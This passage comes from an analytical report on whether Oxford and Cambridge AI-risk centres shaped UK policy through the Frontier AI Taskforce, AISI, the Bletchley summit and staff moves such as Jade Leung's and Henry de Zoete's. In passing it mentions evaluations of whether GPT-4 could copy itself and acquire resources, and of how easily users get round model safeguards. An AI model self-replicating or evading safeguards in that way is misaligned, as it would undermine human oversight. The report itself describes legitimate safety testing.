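| No AI in nuclear command systems | Changed in 2022 to a promise of human political control over nuclear weapons, which left room for some AI |

### The Taskforce, the summit and AISI

On 24 April 2023, three months after the debate, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, nearly 400 times the yearly budget Ord had suggested for the unit he proposed. It renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November. AISI became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

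AISI researches AI safety, follows AI progress and employs technical experts inside government, as Ord wanted his unit to do. But its design came from the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, a small team under an outside chair that could act faster than a ministry. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised the government, favoured that model, and the April announcement named it too.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the most obvious reason for the timing. Within months, ministers in many countries were under pressure to have a policy on such systems. Ord's proposal had been public for two years by then, but the government had not set up a unit. At first the Taskforce was meant to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as to work on safety.

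The government's emphasis moved towards safety over the following months. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street's account listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and said the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research.

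Two papers appeared in the same period, each with authors from GovAI, CSER, CLTR and AI companies. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, came out in the week of the Downing Street meeting. *Frontier AI Regulation*, led by Anderljung, followed in July. They appeared too late to have influenced the government's decision to found the Taskforce, but they could have influenced how it developed.

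Shevlane and his co-authors wanted developers to test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone acquire weapons, and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. They also wanted the results to affect decisions about training and release, and outside evaluators to have access to the models. AISI's early work resembles the proposed tests for dangerous abilities. In May 2024 it published results from tests of five models, which covered chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to act autonomously, and how easily users could get round the safeguards.

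This is a close match, but the companies were already working this way. OpenAI let an outside group test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources before releasing the model in March 2023. The paper's lead author was at Google DeepMind, so the paper set out the industry's thinking as well as GovAI's. The centres helped develop and explain the method that AISI adopted, but they were not its only source.

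*Frontier AI Regulation* had less effect on British law. Anderljung and his co-authors proposed safety standards for frontier models, a requirement for developers to register and report to the authorities, and enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. The government created AISI without any of these powers. AISI could test models only if companies agreed, and it could not stop a release.

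Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The centres had argued this for years. But by then the heads of the leading AI companies had also warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and their warnings probably carried more weight with Sunak because he wanted their investment.

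### Proposals and policy in 2026

In July 2026 AIGI warned Parliament about access to frontier models, and in September a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. The timing does not show that the warning influenced the committee. Anderljung and his co-authors had argued for legal duties on frontier developers in 2023, but Labour, the governing party, had also promised binding rules for those developers in its 2024 manifesto. Labour had not yet kept that promise, which gave the committee a more direct reason to call for a bill.

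On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

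Researchers at the centres had published most of these ideas before. Bostrom wrote at length about self-improving AI in *Superintelligence*, *Future Proof* called for an international norm against AI in nuclear command, and *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended reporting duties and outside scrutiny. But the mathematician I. J. Good had described self-improving machines in 1965, and by 2026 disclosure and independent testing were common demands in AI policy. The case for a link rests on the similarity between these ideas and the centres' work, without a citation or record of advice to support it.

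Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in December. The legal duties that GovAI researchers proposed in 2023 will therefore have to wait.

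## People who moved between the centres and government

A proposal may resemble a later policy because the same person worked on both. Jade Leung contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* and to both 2023 papers on frontier AI. She then became chief technology officer of AISI, which tests models much as one of those papers recommended.

A career like hers shows that someone from a centre had the access and trust of ministers and officials, and probably brought some of the centre's ideas with her, but not that any decision would have gone differently without her. Governments also hire people to carry out policies they have already chosen, so a move into government can be the result of a policy rather than its cause. The order of events matters, as do any jobs the person held in between.

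### Jade Leung

Leung did her doctorate in Oxford's politics department. Her thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), compared AI with aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography, and traced how governments, companies and researchers had cooperated and clashed over each. She predicted that states would become more willing and able to control AI, for instance through export controls, and that researchers would lose political influence. The thesis focused more on power and national security than on extinction. In it she thanked colleagues at GovAI and FHI. One of her examiners was Allan Dafoe, who had started FHI's work on AI governance.

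Jade Leung also helped to found GovAI and was its first head of research and partnerships. By June 2021 she had moved to OpenAI, where she led the governance team. The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung* also lists her time as a partner at Apollo Projects, which invests in young technology companies.

At least one person close to the Taskforce knew Jade Leung's Oxford work well. Matt Clifford, the investor who later advised Sunak on AI and became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, interviewed her for over two hours on his podcast in January 2021. He called her thesis "superb" and introduced her as GovAI's first head of research, without mentioning OpenAI (Clifford 2021, *Jade Leung*). This does not show that he recruited her.

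The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced on 30 October 2023 that she had joined "from OpenAI". The announcement described her work there on regulation, international governance and safety protocols, and recommended her thesis, but did not mention GovAI or FHI. AISI did not announce her appointment as chief technology officer until May 2024, in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), though some accounts say she arrived in that role.

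In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, made Jade Leung his AI adviser in place of Clifford, who had left for personal reasons. She split her time between Downing Street and AISI. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) tied the job to economic growth as well as preparing for the effects of advanced AI. A minister later credited her with setting up AI Growth Zones and securing an AI deal with Ukraine, neither of which had much to do with the centres' proposals.

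Leung gave up her post as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and her full-time job at AISI at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She still advises Andy Burnham's government, now as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Burnham created this taskforce in July 2026 to run the government's AI strategy, and it has no connection with the taskforce of 2023. Leung also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In late October Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian.

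Leung's years at OpenAI make it hard to tell how much of her influence came from Oxford. The government badly needed people who had worked inside the leading companies. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, the technology department employed one frontier AI researcher. Leung could have learned how to test a model before its release as easily at OpenAI as at GovAI. But GovAI may have helped her get the job at OpenAI, since few people had studied AI governance.

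The government had founded the Taskforce six months before it announced her arrival, and Sunak had already said that AISI would follow, so her arrival does not explain why either body exists. She very probably did shape AISI's later work, since the Cabinet Office credits her with a leading role in setting it up and with helping to build its research programme.

### Henry de Zoete

Henry de Zoete moved in the opposite direction. He was a special adviser to Michael Gove at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, and later ran the digital side of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. He also founded businesses that helped consumers save money. He was Sunak's AI adviser from 2023 until July 2024, and led the government's work on the Bletchley summit and the founding of AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

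He became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at AIGI only after leaving Downing Street, so his role in Bletchley and AISI is not evidence of AIGI's influence, although his name on its staff list might suggest otherwise. He entered government through Conservative politics, particularly through Gove and Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former chief adviser.

De Zoete returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that de Zoete would keep his Oxford fellowship. In August he became director of AISI. On 30 November, the day Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI, AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), from de Zoete and his colleague Nate Burnikell.

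A link with AIGI is possible in this second period, because de Zoete had by then spent time among its researchers. But he had already run the government's AI policy for a year before he became their colleague, and he may have taught them as much as he learned from them.

### Other moves

The table lists the moves between the centres and government that official biographies and announcements document best.

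| Person | Centre | Government post | Dates in government | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | GovAI, then part of FHI | Chief technology officer and later vice-chair of AISI; Prime Minister's AI adviser | Since October 2023 | Centre, OpenAI, government |
| Markus Anderljung | GovAI | Senior AI policy specialist, Cabinet Office | Not given | Secondment |
| Shahar Avin | CSER | Joint leader of an AISI grant programme | Announced May 2024 | Secondment |
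| Henry de Zoete | AIGI | Prime Minister's AI adviser; director of AISI | 2023 to July 2024; since March 2026 | Government, centre, government |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | AIGI | Adviser to the Technology Secretary | From April 2023 | Government, then centre |
| John Lidiard | GovAI | Senior policy adviser; worked on AISI's misuse tests | Not given | Government, then centre |

Markus Anderljung of GovAI had the most direct access to the policy his centre worked on. He says he advised the Cabinet Office on how Britain should regulate AI. Despite that access, ministers preferred another course, and Britain still has no law of the kind he proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

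Avin had some control over public money when he joined AISI on secondment from CSER. He came to lead an £8.5 million grant programme with Christopher Summerfield, one of AISI's research directors, according to Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*. The grants were for research on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Until then AISI had concentrated on the models themselves, according to its *Systemic AI safety fast grants*. Avin thus helped to widen AISI's work to include harms that AI was already causing.

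Rajkumar's case resembles de Zoete's. He paused a doctorate at Cambridge to join the department, where he was the only AI researcher in June 2023. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* credits him with co-founding AISI and helping to create the Bletchley summit, but he did both before he became a visiting fellow there. At Cambridge, Haydn Belfield worked for a Labour member of the shadow cabinet before he joined CSER, so he brought knowledge of Parliament to the centre rather than moving from it into government. He is also an associate fellow of CFI, the only one of the five centres missing from the table.

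In *Governing AI for the public good*, published by the Oxford Martin School in January 2026, AIGI said that it had affiliates in senior roles at AISI. It did not name them or say whether they had joined AIGI before or after taking those jobs, and the cases of de Zoete and Rajkumar show that the order cannot be assumed.

### University posts outside the centres

Many of the academics who worked for the Frontier AI Taskforce and AISI came from Oxford or Cambridge but not from one of the centres. The Taskforce introduced two of them in its first progress report, in September 2023. Yarin Gal, its research director, led a machine learning group at Oxford and kept his university post. David Krueger, who helped plan the research before the summit, led a group working on deep learning and AI alignment at Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning lab. The Taskforce did not mention a post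 at any of the five centres for either man, though a short announcement might well leave out an unpaid affiliation.

Krueger's subject overlapped with CSER's, so he may have shared many of its concerns, but that does not mean CSER placed him in government. The institutions' names also make it easy to overstate CSER's role in appointments. For example, Adam Beaumont, AISI's director from autumn 2025, had a fellowship at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which is separate from CSER.

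In the Taskforce's account, most of the other early recruits had no connection with either university. They had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three American AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and over 100 technical staff by mid-2026.

### The Citizens' investigation

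In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the journalistic non-profit The Citizens accused the Taskforce of being "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times published a shorter version as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The Citizens argued that large technology companies and effective altruism had together turned the government's attention to a distant apocalypse. It argued that this benefited the companies by distracting from harms they were already causing, such as biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation.

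The evidence concerned the money and personal ties of four people:

- Clifford's investment company had raised £130 million the year before from backers who included two founders of DeepMind.
- Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher on the advisory board, ran an institute in Montreal to which Google had committed $10 million since 2016.
- Paul Christiano, another adviser, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was advising the funder and living with its executive director.
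- Krueger had received about $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, and had helped Bengio's institute to obtain another $2.4 million.

Christiano's case raised a fair question about conflicts of interest. The Taskforce was about to examine OpenAI's models, and it had also partnered with part of the research organisation he had co-founded. The Citizens asked the technology department whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and got no reply.

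But The Citizens did not identify any decision that these ties had changed. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally" received his $2.3 million, but the longer version only lists the grants, and academics commonly spend such grants on staff and equipment. The investigation covered only three of the seven advisers the Taskforce had named in September. It left out the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), two other national security officials and a family doctor.

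None of the five centres appears in the investigation, nor does Leung, who had closer ties to them than anyone named in it. The investigation's link to Oxford and Cambridge is through shared funders. Open Philanthropy was also FHI's largest funder and had supported GovAI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had funded both GovAI and Krueger. People who share a funder are more likely to know one another and think alike, but they do not necessarily act together.

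The department also did not respond to the request for comment, and neither version includes a reply from the four people. The government had already said that Hogarth and the department were responsible for handling any conflicts of interest he had, and that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy. The Citizens asked what that meant in practice for the other members, a reasonable question because the body depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

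### Present harms and AISI's later leadership

The Taskforce gave some attention to present harms. It announced the appointment of Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, on the same day as Leung's, and "societal harm" was one of the four subjects it chose for its demonstrations at Bletchley. But Chowdhury had left by February 2024, a departure Buckley (2024) called a "notable loss" in *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*.

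By 2026 AISI had a Societal Impacts team. A job advertisement for the team, *Research Engineer* (2026), lists crime, trust in information and psychological wellbeing among its subjects. The Citizens was therefore wrong to suggest that people worried about catastrophe would leave no room for present harms. Of the three harms it cared about most, disinformation would fall under the listed subjects, but biased algorithms and monopolies are not on the list and still seem to get little attention.

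The backgrounds of AISI's directors do not easily support the claim that effective altruists captured it. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, came from the Prime Minister's private office. His replacement, Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took his appointment as a sign that AISI would focus on national security. De Zoete came from politics and business.

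The technical leaders matter too, because a director does not choose every research question. Leung came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes AISI as staffed by former OpenAI and Google employees. The Citizens' concern about closeness to the industry is therefore better supported than its concern about effective altruism, though the two overlap because some of the companies' safety researchers belong to that movement.

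Other organisations have also placed people in the technology department. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026) reports that the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme and then seconded them straight back to the same job. None of the documented secondments from the Oxford and Cambridge centres was to such a senior post.

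Clifford's interests came up again in September 2026, in a parliamentary letter with a question about how the government had assessed them. He had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the state agency that funds high-risk research.
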